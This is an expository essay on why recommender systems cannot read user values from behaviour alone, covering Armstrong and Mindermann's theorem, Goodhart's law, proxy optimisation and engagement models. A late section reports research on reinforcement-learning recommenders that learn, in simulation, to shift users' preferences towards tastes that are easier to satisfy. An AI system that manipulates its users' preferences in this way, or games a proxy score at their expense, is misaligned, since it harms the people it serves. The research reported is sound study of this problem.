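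Researchers knew from the start that the same behaviour can fit different accounts of what a person values. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that a reward of zero for everything always fits, because someone who cares about nothing has no reason to act differently. Doubling all the rewards also leaves the same choices best. That is harmless when software serves one person, but it matters when a platform weighs users against each other, because behaviour doesn't show whether one user cares more than another, just as a rating point may not mean the same thing to everyone. Other ambiguities arise from observing a person in too few situations. Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), showed that observing more situations can remove these, and that in one of their settings a small number is enough.

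Amin and Singh assumed that the person acts optimally. Many later methods assume that people choose better options more often but make random slips. These methods work badly when the mistakes are systematic. If autoplay keeps someone awake every night, such a method treats each night as further evidence that she wants to be awake. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward function is wrong. To apply their conditions, though, a designer has to know how users depart from the model.

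### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into two parts. The reward function R gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action a in each state s, where a state might be "1 a.m., a video has just ended". The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's rationality, biases and bad habits. The behaviour itself is a policy π, a complete list of what the person would do in every state. A planner and a reward function fit the behaviour if

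p(R) = π

The observer in this set-up knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so further observation could add nothing.

The theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. So the behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. It hardly limits the planner either, because it rules out only planners that don't produce π for any reward function.

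The theorem applies to an observer who assumes nothing about how people work. Such an observer cannot reject a planner that ignores its reward function on the grounds that nobody believes people work that way, because that is itself an assumption about how people work.

### A late night, explained four ways

Suppose a user watches videos in bed until 2 a.m. The natural explanation is that she wanted to be asleep by midnight and autoplay wore down her resolve. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward function that fit any behaviour, including hers. Two of them use a reward function R_π, which gives 1 to the action she takes in each state and 0 to all others.

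| Pair | What she wants | How she chooses | How a platform would serve her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | She does what she does, whatever the rewards | Any feed is as good as any other |
| Greedy planner, R_π | To do exactly what she does | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Change nothing, because the night went perfectly |
| Anti-greedy planner, −R_π | To do anything except what she does | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Stop her from doing whatever she is about to do |

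Now suppose she also sets a bedtime timer, overrides it, and says in a survey the next morning that she regrets the evening. Setting a timer and answering a survey are actions too, so they are part of π, and the greedy pair rewards her for saying that she has regrets. The theorem therefore applies to ratings and surveys as well. A platform that takes her answer as a sincere report of what she wants is assuming something about her planner, though something most people would grant. The assumption is also useful, because stating a wish is often much easier than acting it out. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* gives the example of asking for coffee at eight every morning, rather than making it at eight for several days so that a machine can learn the pattern.

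All four explanations predict the same behaviour. A platform could know for certain that she will watch the next video and still not know whether to offer it. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* similarly distinguishes between attributing goals to people to predict what they will do and attributing goals to them to give them what they want.

### How wrong a platform could be

Regret measures how much worse off the user is than she would have been under the best possible policy for her. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound on it from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, who studied software that learns from a reward signal it can't fully trust. If σ is the platform's policy for choosing what to show, then

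max over R of Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ × max over σ′ and R of Reg(σ′, R)

Whatever the platform does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 per evening, and over 100 evenings the best feed would be worth 90 to the user and the worst 10. Under the opposite reward function, an evening worth r is worth 1 − r, so a feed worth G is worth 100 − G, and the best feed is again worth 90. The platform observes the same behaviour in both cases, so it cannot choose a different feed for each. Its regret is 90 − G in one case and G − 10 in the other. These add up to 80, so at least one of them is 40 or more. If 80 is the largest possible regret, the platform cannot guarantee less than half of it.

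This is a worst case that assumes every reward function is possible. Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because a signal that can be wrong in any way has no connection with the truth. They respond by specifying the connection, for example by identifying some states in which the signal is certain to be right. Nobody seriously thinks that users are as likely to hate everything they choose as to like it. The bound describes how badly a system can do when its designers assume nothing about the signal, and real platforms may do much better.

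### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists usually choose a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether the same principle, Occam's razor, would pick out the natural explanation of someone's behaviour. They measured an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it.

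Given a program for the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, a little extra code can apply its planner to its reward function and yield π. A little more code turns π into any of the degenerate pairs. The indifferent pair, for example, only needs a planner that outputs π regardless of the reward, and a reward of zero. So the degenerate pairs are always among the simplest, and the natural explanation can be only slightly simpler, if at all.

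Simplicity also fails to distinguish an explanation from one that reverses the user's values. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then does what p would do. The pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R), because the two reversals cancel out, and it takes hardly any more code. One explanation of the late-night user is that she wants to sleep but is bad at resisting videos. The reversed explanation is that she wants to lose sleep but systematically acts against her own wishes by trying to sleep, and autoplay interferes with her attempts.

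Armstrong and Mindermann proved both results, but only for "reasonable" programming languages. The length of a program depends on the language, and someone could design a language in which the natural explanation is the single symbol 0 and every other explanation is enormously long. They call a language reasonable if steps such as applying a planner or reversing two signs add no more than a constant c to the length, where c is "intuitively low enough". They acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. But ordinary languages can express these steps briefly, and a designer who chose a special language to favour the right answer would have put the missing assumption into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that counting running time as well as length doesn't help.

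They also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the natural explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A full account of someone's biases must specify the size of each. In anchoring experiments, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, so the natural explanation contains choices that the behaviour doesn't determine. And philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of separating goals from mistakes without finding one.

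This part is open to the objection that human behaviour takes a long program to describe in any case, and if people really do have something like goals and biases, the shortest description might refer to them. The natural explanation would then be no longer than its rivals. But it would only tie with the degenerate pairs and with its own mirror image, so simplicity still wouldn't single it out, and platforms would face the problem even if the conjecture were false.

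A platform has to choose between descriptions of its user that fit the same behaviour, because they lead to different feeds. This answers a broader objection, that the same reasoning would cast doubt on the laws of physics, since a list of every event in history fits the evidence as well as they do. Someone who only wants to predict events doesn't have to choose between descriptions that make the same predictions.

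### From "is" to "ought"

Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of the gap between "is" and "ought" described by the philosopher David Hume. Facts about how things are never imply how they ought to be without a premise about what ought to be. Here the behaviour is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought". To infer the reward function from behaviour, an observer needs a view about which planners and reward functions are plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann call such views normative assumptions because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

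The parallel isn't exact. What a user wants is arguably a fact about her, even if her behaviour doesn't reveal it, and other facts might help establish it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head might be able to tell which goal she had, but only if they already knew which parts of it stood for cards, money and Bob. The procedure itself doesn't show this.

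A second gap for recommenders, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not address, is between what users want and what the platform ought to show them. Even if designers knew every user's reward function, they would still have to decide whose values count and how to combine them, which Seth Baum calls standing and aggregation. They would also have to decide whether to satisfy someone's wish to see a classmate humiliated.

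The theorem gives Stray and colleagues' claim a firmer basis than their own paper does. Any method that infers value from behaviour assumes something about how people choose, and a designer who hasn't stated an assumption has probably assumed that clicks reveal benefit. But the theorem doesn't show that the assumption has to be large or controversial. Hardly anyone would object to assuming that people do not usually work against all their own wishes, and that would rule out the mirror images. Ruling out the degenerate pairs one at a time wouldn't work, because slight variations on them would remain, but a few general assumptions might be enough.

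### Small assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann regard their result as "no reason for despair" and hope that a minimal set of normative assumptions, together with enough data, will do the job. Anwar and colleagues offer a good example for recommenders. In their model each item has some enrichment u, its inherent value to the user, and some temptation v, its immediate appeal. Users choose the item with the highest value of

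λ_C × u + (1 − λ_C) × v

and later rate it according to a similar sum with a different weight, λ_F. The key assumption is that λ_F is greater than λ_C, meaning that enrichment counts for more when people rate than when they choose. The researchers justify this by arguing that rating usually involves more reflection.

Here is an invented case in which λ_C is 0.4 and λ_F is 0.8.

| | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
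|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 2 | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| Dating show | 3 | 8 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

The user picks the dating show, although she would rate the documentary higher. The dating show would count as better for her under revealed preference, but not under Anwar and colleagues' model.

If we swap the enrichment and temptation columns, so that the dating show is the enriching one, and set λ_C to 0.6 and λ_F to 0.2, all four scores stay the same. These values would describe a user who gets a lot out of dating shows and rates documentaries highly because doing so feels cultivated. Her choices and ratings match the original user's, so a designer can tell the two apart only by assuming that λ_F is greater than λ_C, which is probably true of most people most of the time.

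The model also needs a value for what the user would otherwise be doing. One of the researchers once rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and then saw it on a 15-hour flight, when there was little else to do. Recommending enriching items doesn't help if people don't choose them, so the method maximises the enrichment that users actually consume, on or off the platform. On simulated data and on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, it did better than recommenders that assumed that choices show what users value and those that considered only enrichment. For the user who is awake at 2 a.m., the alternative is sleep, and if sleep would do her more good than any video, it may be best to recommend nothing. Anwar and colleagues propose asking users about their alternatives as well as about the items, which again relies on the assumption about ratings.

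### Agreement about other people's mistakes

Most people who heard about the late night would say she stayed up longer than she really wanted to. People make such judgements all the time and often agree, which ought to be impossible if the problem were as hopeless as the theorem suggests.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people share normative assumptions which they did not learn from observation alone. A platform could use this agreement by asking people to judge which sessions were mistakes and training a model on their answers, without anyone having to write the assumptions down. Writing them down would be hard because recognising a mistake, like having social skills, is easy for people but very difficult to specify in code. The designer would still be assuming that the common judgement is right, and would have to choose the judges.

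The agreement also has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study that found Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky on the Allais paradox, a pair of gambles in which many people's choices break a standard rule of rational decision-making. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of the questions can also affect how people assess their own values. It is easy to judge that "she should have gone to bed", but much harder to judge whether someone who reads political news for three hours a day is making a mistake, and a global platform has users who would disagree about the answer.

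### Return visits as a sign of considered preference

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta (2024) propose a way to infer what users value without asking them. They draw on psychologists' distinction between System 1 thinking, which is quick and impulsive, and System 2 thinking, which is slow and guided by long-term goals. Likes and watch time reflect both, but they argue that a user's decision to come back the next week is more likely to reflect whether the platform was useful.

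They model visits as a Hawkes process, in which every visit temporarily raises the chance of another. Each past session adds two terms to the rate at which the user returns:

α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t)

Here t is the time since the session, α₁ measures how strongly the session appealed to impulse, and α₂ measures how useful it was. The β terms set how quickly each effect fades. The crucial assumption is that β₁ is larger than β₂, so the pull of impulse fades faster. The main experiments set β₁ to 4 and β₂ to 1. If the αs are equal, the impulse term is then four times as large as the utility term right after a session, but one unit of time later the utility term is about five times as large as the impulse term.

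Agarwal and colleagues proved that the timing of visits is enough to recover both sets of preferences if the two effects fade at different rates, the sessions are varied enough, and what the user sees does not depend on when they visited before. Real feeds would often break the last condition. In simulations with 1,000 items, their method found the items with the highest utility. Ranking by a mixture of impulse and utility, a proxy for engagement, gave almost half as much utility even when the two were only slightly at odds. However, the simulated users behaved as the model assumes, so these tests show that the method can recover such preferences, not that real people have them. When the two effects faded at the same rate, the errors in the estimated preferences were very high.

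The mathematics separates a fast effect from a slow one, but calling the slow one utility is a further assumption. Long-term addiction, which Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model, may also bring a gambler back to a betting site for years. Conversely, someone who finds a good job through a job site may not visit it again for years, so by this measure the site's most useful recommendation could look like one of its worst. The researchers cite evidence that utility and long-term retention are positively correlated, and they expect their method to be a better guide than engagement even if the model is only roughly right. That may be true for a news or video service, but it is still a judgement about which habits are good for people, and a designer would have to make it separately for each kind of product.

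### Are preferences the right target?

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that efforts to infer preferences from behaviour recover the wrong thing. A preference ordering records that someone chose A over B, but not why. If a person puts their career before their relationships, the ordering looks the same whether they are ambitious or giving in to pressure from others. It combines impulse, addiction, passing fashions and deeply held values in one ranking. More information is lost higher up in the company, where managers reduce a wish for meaningful connection to engagement, then daily active users, then quarterly revenue.

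Economists and philosophers have tried to correct preferences, for example by excluding choices made under addiction or by asking what people would want if they were fully informed. Edelman and colleagues reply that each correction depends on a standard from outside the preferences themselves, because someone has to decide which conditions disqualify a choice and how much information counts as full. This conclusion is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's, but it comes from the philosophy of value rather than a theorem. Edelman and colleagues add that even a survey needs some theory of value, because someone has to select a few comparisons to ask about from infinitely many.

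One proposal is to use "thick" models of value, which specify what can count as a value and how values relate to each other, without dictating which ones people should hold. In the best-developed example, moral graph elicitation, a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Someone who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" might end up caring about whether the girl could talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judge whether a person who moved from one value to another would have become wiser. These judgements form a graph, which an algorithm uses to identify the values that people consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even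 if their own value was not selected.

An interview like this might discover that the late-night user was looking for a way to unwind, or for something to talk about with her friends, neither of which is the same as wanting more videos. But the method also depends on assumptions. It counts only considerations that are part of living well, excludes those that are only means to something else, such as getting rich, and measures progress by people's judgements about wisdom. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that they are taking a stance and that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working implementations. A recommender would also need a way to turn "time to unwind" into a score for each of several thousand candidate videos, and the moral graph example does not show how to do this.

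## What happens when a proxy is optimised

Clicks, return visits, ratings and interviews are all proxies for value, and a recommender optimises them. It picks the highest-scoring items out of thousands, and engineers keep adjusting it to raise the average score.

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a regular pattern in the data tends to break down once people try to use it for control. The name now covers several failures. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together, but each needs a different remedy.

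### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Regressional Goodhart can arise from measurement error alone. Suppose a platform's prediction of how satisfying a video will be equals the true satisfaction plus a random error. Videos reach the top of the ranking partly because they are good and partly because the errors raised their scores. If satisfaction and error are both normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, a video with a predicted score of 3 has an expected true score of 1.5, which is half the prediction but still above average.

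The problem gets worse when some predictions have larger errors than others. If predictions for new creators have an error with a standard deviation of 2, a video of theirs with a predicted value of 3 has an expected value of only 0.6, and the ranking will put such videos above better ones by familiar creators. A designer who knows how large the errors are can shrink the predictions accordingly. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, therefore treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to address, although Manheim and Garrabrant point out that it affects every inexact measure to some degree.

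In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. The law is more likely to hold when the tail is long, meaning that extreme gaps are fairly common. If a few posts get enormous engagement for reasons unrelated to their value, a feed that selects strongly for engagement will consist largely of those posts.

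In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its earlier relationship to the goal no longer holds. People may well spend longer on the videos they like when the videos are of ordinary length. But a recommender that maximises watch time will favour whatever produces the longest sessions, and someone whose phone has been playing videos for six hours may be asleep. In other cases, the analyst's model was too simple from the start. If users are a little happier with each extra football clip up to three a day, a straight line fits the data well, but extending it to forty clips predicts an implausibly large gain in happiness. Such failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because data from ordinary use show few signs of them.

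Causal Goodhart happens when the designer's own intervention breaks the link between measure and goal. Close friends comment on each other's posts, so comments are a reasonable sign of closeness. If the platform adds one-tap suggested replies, the number of comments rises without friends becoming any closer. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) discusses a related case, the MusicLab experiment, in which participants saw songs by unknown artists ranked by earlier downloads. A high position attracted more downloads, which kept the song near the top, so the ranking created much of the popularity it was supposed to measure. A few songs came to dominate, the hits varied widely between otherwise identical runs, and a song's quality, as measured in a control group, predicted its popularity poorly.

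Adversarial Goodhart happens when other people react to the proxy. Once creators know that a copied link counts as much as 40 likes, as it did in X's code in August 2026, they have a reason to ask followers to copy links. Some creators want an audience for their own purposes, such as selling supplements. Others respond to a reward that the platform offers, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Similarly, if a platform pays creators per view, they may split a video into six parts to get more views. Better prediction doesn't help, because the model may correctly predict that people will copy the link.

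The blog post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category and that the original law doesn't seem to have been about regressional errors. The point about the original law is probably right, since a noisy measure gives disappointing results even if the statistical relationship never changes. But the difference between noise and a collapse of that relationship is what matters to a designer, and the taxonomy makes it easier to see.

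### What happens to whatever the proxy leaves out

A proxy can fail because it leaves something out, even if it perfectly measures what it is meant to measure and nobody games it. Suppose a feed has 10 units of attention to divide between entertainment, a, and information, b, and its value to the user is √a + √b, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The platform can measure only entertainment and steadily raises it from 4 units.

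| Entertainment (a) | Information (b) | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4.45 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The first unit of extra entertainment makes the user slightly better off. By six units the gain has gone, and at ten the user is much worse off than at the start. The platform's own measure rises with every unit, and an early test would have shown that the change was good for users.

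Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and value rises with each of them. A machine optimises a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all rise indefinitely, and each has a floor below which it cannot fall. If the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

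An omitted attribute can reach its floor without disaster. In the example, information cannot fall below zero, so value cannot fall below 3.16. The main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no such limit. Under those conditions, for any level of value, however low, complete optimisation of the proxy will bring value to that level or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds whichever attributes the proxy includes and whichever algorithm is used. Trust and health are plausible examples of attributes that can keep getting worse.

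The theorem holds if, and only if, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (In mathematical terms, the set of feasible states with at least a given value must be compact, for every such value.) Diminishing returns are one common reason for this to be true. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

where U is value, C measures the use of resources and sᵢ is the amount of the attribute. Sensitivity is roughly the extra value gained by spending a little more of the resource on that attribute. The condition is met if sensitivity shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, the attributes contribute separately to value and to the use of resources, and more of an attribute always costs at least some minimum amount.

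The paper's example is a recommender with four attributes, which are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Value is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7, which gives a value of 16. Shifting resources towards revenue and engagement can raise value to 20, when all four are at 5. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement, optimisation continues until those two reach about 7.1 and the others reach zero, which lowers value to 14.1. In the paper's simulation, value also rises at first and later falls below where it started, whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

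### Three remedies and what they require

One remedy is to forbid the machine to change any attribute the proxy omits. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in value, provided the proxy weighs its own attributes correctly. In the example with square roots, the platform could not raise entertainment while every unit of attention was in use, because doing so would reduce information. If removing duplicate posts freed some attention, the platform could use it to raise entertainment and leave information unchanged.

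People can also revise the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the machine might destroy any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, because the only safe instruction is then to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning it lowers omitted attributes only as far as it needs to. Under this assumption, small improvements in the proxy increase value if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities. At the starting point, where entertainment is 4 and information is 6, their sensitivities are 0.25 and 0.20, so raising entertainment is right. When both reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designer should stop. If the designer doesn't check again until entertainment has reached 7, the user is already worse off than at the start.

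Combining the two remedies leads to the best state. At each step the proxy contains the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivities, and the rest stay fixed. Suppose three attributes share 12 units in amounts of 1, 4 and 7, and value is again the sum of the square roots. Rebalancing only the first and last makes all three amounts 4 and raises value from 5.65 to its maximum of 6.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer objected that finding the most sensitive attributes requires the true value function, and a designer who had that could optimise it directly. This difficulty is serious but not quite fatal, because it is easier to know that a feed currently has too little information in it than to write down how much information is worth in every possible state. But the designer would have to make that judgement repeatedly as the feed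 changed.

The same reviewer doubted that it is good to hold everything else constant. If a tree is growing and its height isn't in the proxy, the machine has to keep cutting it back to hold its height constant. A recommender under such a rule might have to suppress friendships that were forming without its help. Another reviewer thought that much of the result depended on the assumption that more of every attribute is always better and always requires resources. The NeurIPS meta-review also listed relevance to current real-world settings as a concern.

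For recommenders, that assumption matters most where the omitted attribute helps the proxy. Stray and colleagues report that more diverse recommendations typically raise both satisfaction and engagement, up to a point. A platform that maximised engagement would then keep some diversity rather than let it fall to its minimum. The theorem also concerns optimisation taken to its limit, so it does not show whether a particular platform is still at the stage where pushing the proxy helps or is well past it.

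### A platform that only wants its users to be happy

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, models a platform whose only aim is its users' well-being. This excludes the common explanation for bad feeds, that platforms are greedy for the advertising revenue from more time on the app. The platform in the model cannot observe well-being, so it treats longer sessions as a sign that people are enjoying themselves. The researchers compare it to a host who refills a bowl of crisps because his guests finished it, when some of them were hoping he would take it away.

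In a model with four parameters, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self (its "moreishness") |
| q | The chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more (its "span") |
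| v | The average value of an item to the reflective self, while it still wants more |
| W | The value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes |

A session has two parts. In the first, the user is still getting something out of the feed. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item yields a net benefit of v − W. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going. This lasts a further p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs the user W in lost time and gives nothing back. So

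expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it knows what the impulsive self is like. It opens the app only if expected welfare is not negative. Otherwise welfare and session length are both zero.

Suppose v = 2 and W = 1, and the platform tests two changes to its current feed. Feed A has more items that are hard to resist, and feed B has more that hold the user's real interest.

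| | p | q | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current feed | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Feed A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Feed B | 0.5 | 0.875 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from 6 items to 9. Feed A cuts the user's original benefit by three-quarters, while feed B nearly doubles it. Even a well-intentioned platform has no reason to prefer one feed to the other if it judges them only by average session length.

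If engineers keep making feed A more moreish, sessions keep getting longer until p reaches about 0.83, where the average session is 10 items long and welfare is exactly zero. Any further increase makes the user quit, so session length falls from 10 items to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when only moreishness changes, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no benefit. They suggest that this is why people who announce that they are deleting an account are often among a platform's heaviest users.

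Moreishness isn't always bad, because items that are hard to resist may also be better. Suppose that v is 2 + 0.8p, with q still at 0.8. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 increases both welfare and session length from 5 to 6. Beyond 0.5, sessions continue to lengthen while welfare falls, so the engagement metric is a good guide to welfare only up to that point.

Maximising engagement can lower welfare even when users don't act on impulse. Suppose p is zero and the platform replaces a short, useful video (q = 0.8, v = 2) with a long series that gets to the point slowly (q = 0.9, v = 1.4). The average session doubles from 5 items to 10, but welfare drops from 5 to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that whenever the most engaging feed is strictly worse for the user than the best one, it must either be more moreish or have both a longer span and a lower value per item. If none of the available content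 is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

### Telling the two kinds of feed apart

Average session length can't separate feed A from feed B, because users of both see 9 items on average. The platform could tell the feeds apart by asking users how many items they had wanted to see. Users of feed A would answer 5 on average, and users of feed B would answer 8. Minimising the gap between items seen and items wanted would be a mistake, however, since people who never open the app see no unwanted items.

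The platform could also collect a rating after each session and compare long sessions with short ones. In feed A, sessions of 5 and 20 items are both worth 1 to the user on average, whereas in feed B they are worth about 3 and about 17. The platform could track how many people open the app, too. If sessions get longer while fewer people start one, the feed has probably become more moreish.

Experiments with the design offer further clues. A suggested break gives the reflective self a chance to take over, so if many users leave right after one, they were probably no longer getting much from the feed. Autoplay reduces that chance, so if it increases the viewing of celebrity gossip far more than the viewing of science videos, gossip is probably the more moreish of the two. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that these inferences require a prior view of how breaks and autoplay affect people,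 which cannot come from the data alone.

They also consider pages where users choose from several thumbnails. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of appealing to the impulsive self, a page of five has a 67% chance of including at least one that does. More thumbnails also make it more likely that the page includes something worthwhile. Maximising engagement therefore tends to produce more options than is best for the user, though not always, because a wary user may respond to more options by becoming pickier and leaving sooner.

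The model is a demonstration rather than a measurement. It assumes that every item comes from the same distribution, that users do not change, and that they can estimate in advance what a visit will be worth to them. It also treats the reflective self's wishes as the user's real ones, a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. Because the model deliberately leaves out money, it cannot show how much of real users' regret comes from an honest misreading of their behaviour and how much from advertising.

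### When the feed changes what users want

The models so far treat users' preferences as fixed. A feed can change what people like, which gives a recommender another way to raise its score. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies the incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Some tastes have more content to match them, and people with strong tastes may click more reliably than people with mild ones. A recommender that uses reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over many sessions can learn to shift users towards these tastes without anyone programming it to do so or noticing that it does.

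Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. The users chose items partly at random and drifted towards preferences they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which allowed a recommender to get more engagement from them. The researchers then scored each recommender's choices against three sets of preferences: those users had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed if shown random items (the paper calls these shifts "natural").

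| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises long-term engagement, with penalties | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without penalties did best when judged by users' preferences at the moment. It did worst by both of the other standards, and by those standards its users would have been better off with items they felt neutral about. Even the recommender that looked only one step ahead moved users in the same direction, though less far.

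The bottom row shows a recommender that Carroll and colleagues trained on all three scores. It produced somewhat less engagement but did far better on the other two scores, which is unsurprising because it was trained on them. The researchers chose to weight the three scores equally. They call the approach risk-averse because they don't claim to know which changes in taste are good, and instead penalise departures from a few changes that they somewhat trust. This may also penalise a recommender for introducing someone to a lasting interest.

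The method worked almost as well with a model of users' preferences learned only from what they had seen and chosen, which is data that platforms have. It still required an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. The simulation cannot show that real recommenders manipulate anyone, because the researchers designed the environment so that manipulation would be rewarded. They noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation happens in practice.

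### Which preferences should count?

If a feed changes people's preferences, "give users what they want" no longer identifies a single target. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. The first exposure scores −100 by his preferences at the time, and each later one scores +100. Over three steps the total is +100, so a system that maximises the sum of momentary satisfaction will convert him. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement implicitly maximise this sum, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

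The paper calls a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every set of preferences that the person might come to have. Bob's situation is ambiguous because he wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories before his conversion, but always to show him them afterwards. The paper compares eight ways of choosing a target and finds a flaw in each.

| Which preferences count | Main problem |
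|---|---|
| Those of each moment | It pays to convert Bob |
| Those at the end | It pays even more, because his earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those at the start | They lock him in, even if he would later have changed his mind for good reasons |
| Those he would have developed without the system | The system gives up on helping him to improve on them |
| Those of each moment, with any influence on him forbidden | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
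| Those of the next moment only | It can still pay to influence him, and the system is less capable |
| One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All of them, acting only where every version of Bob is at least as well off as without the system | Often the only permitted action is to do nothing |

A recommender that looks only one step ahead cannot plan to benefit from gradually changing its users, but it can still use quick forms of influence that do damage later. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now and erodes trust later. Only a system that looks further ahead can account for that lost trust, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

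Most readers will feel that Bob's original preferences are the real ones. But if the conspiracy theories were replaced with opera, which he dislikes at first and comes to love, many people would say that the system had done him a favour, even though the numbers could be exactly the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue more generally that changing the story without changing the mathematics can reverse our judgement, so we may not be able to infer the right target from the structure of the problem. A platform with a perfect record of Bob's preferences at every moment would still need a view about which changes are legitimate.

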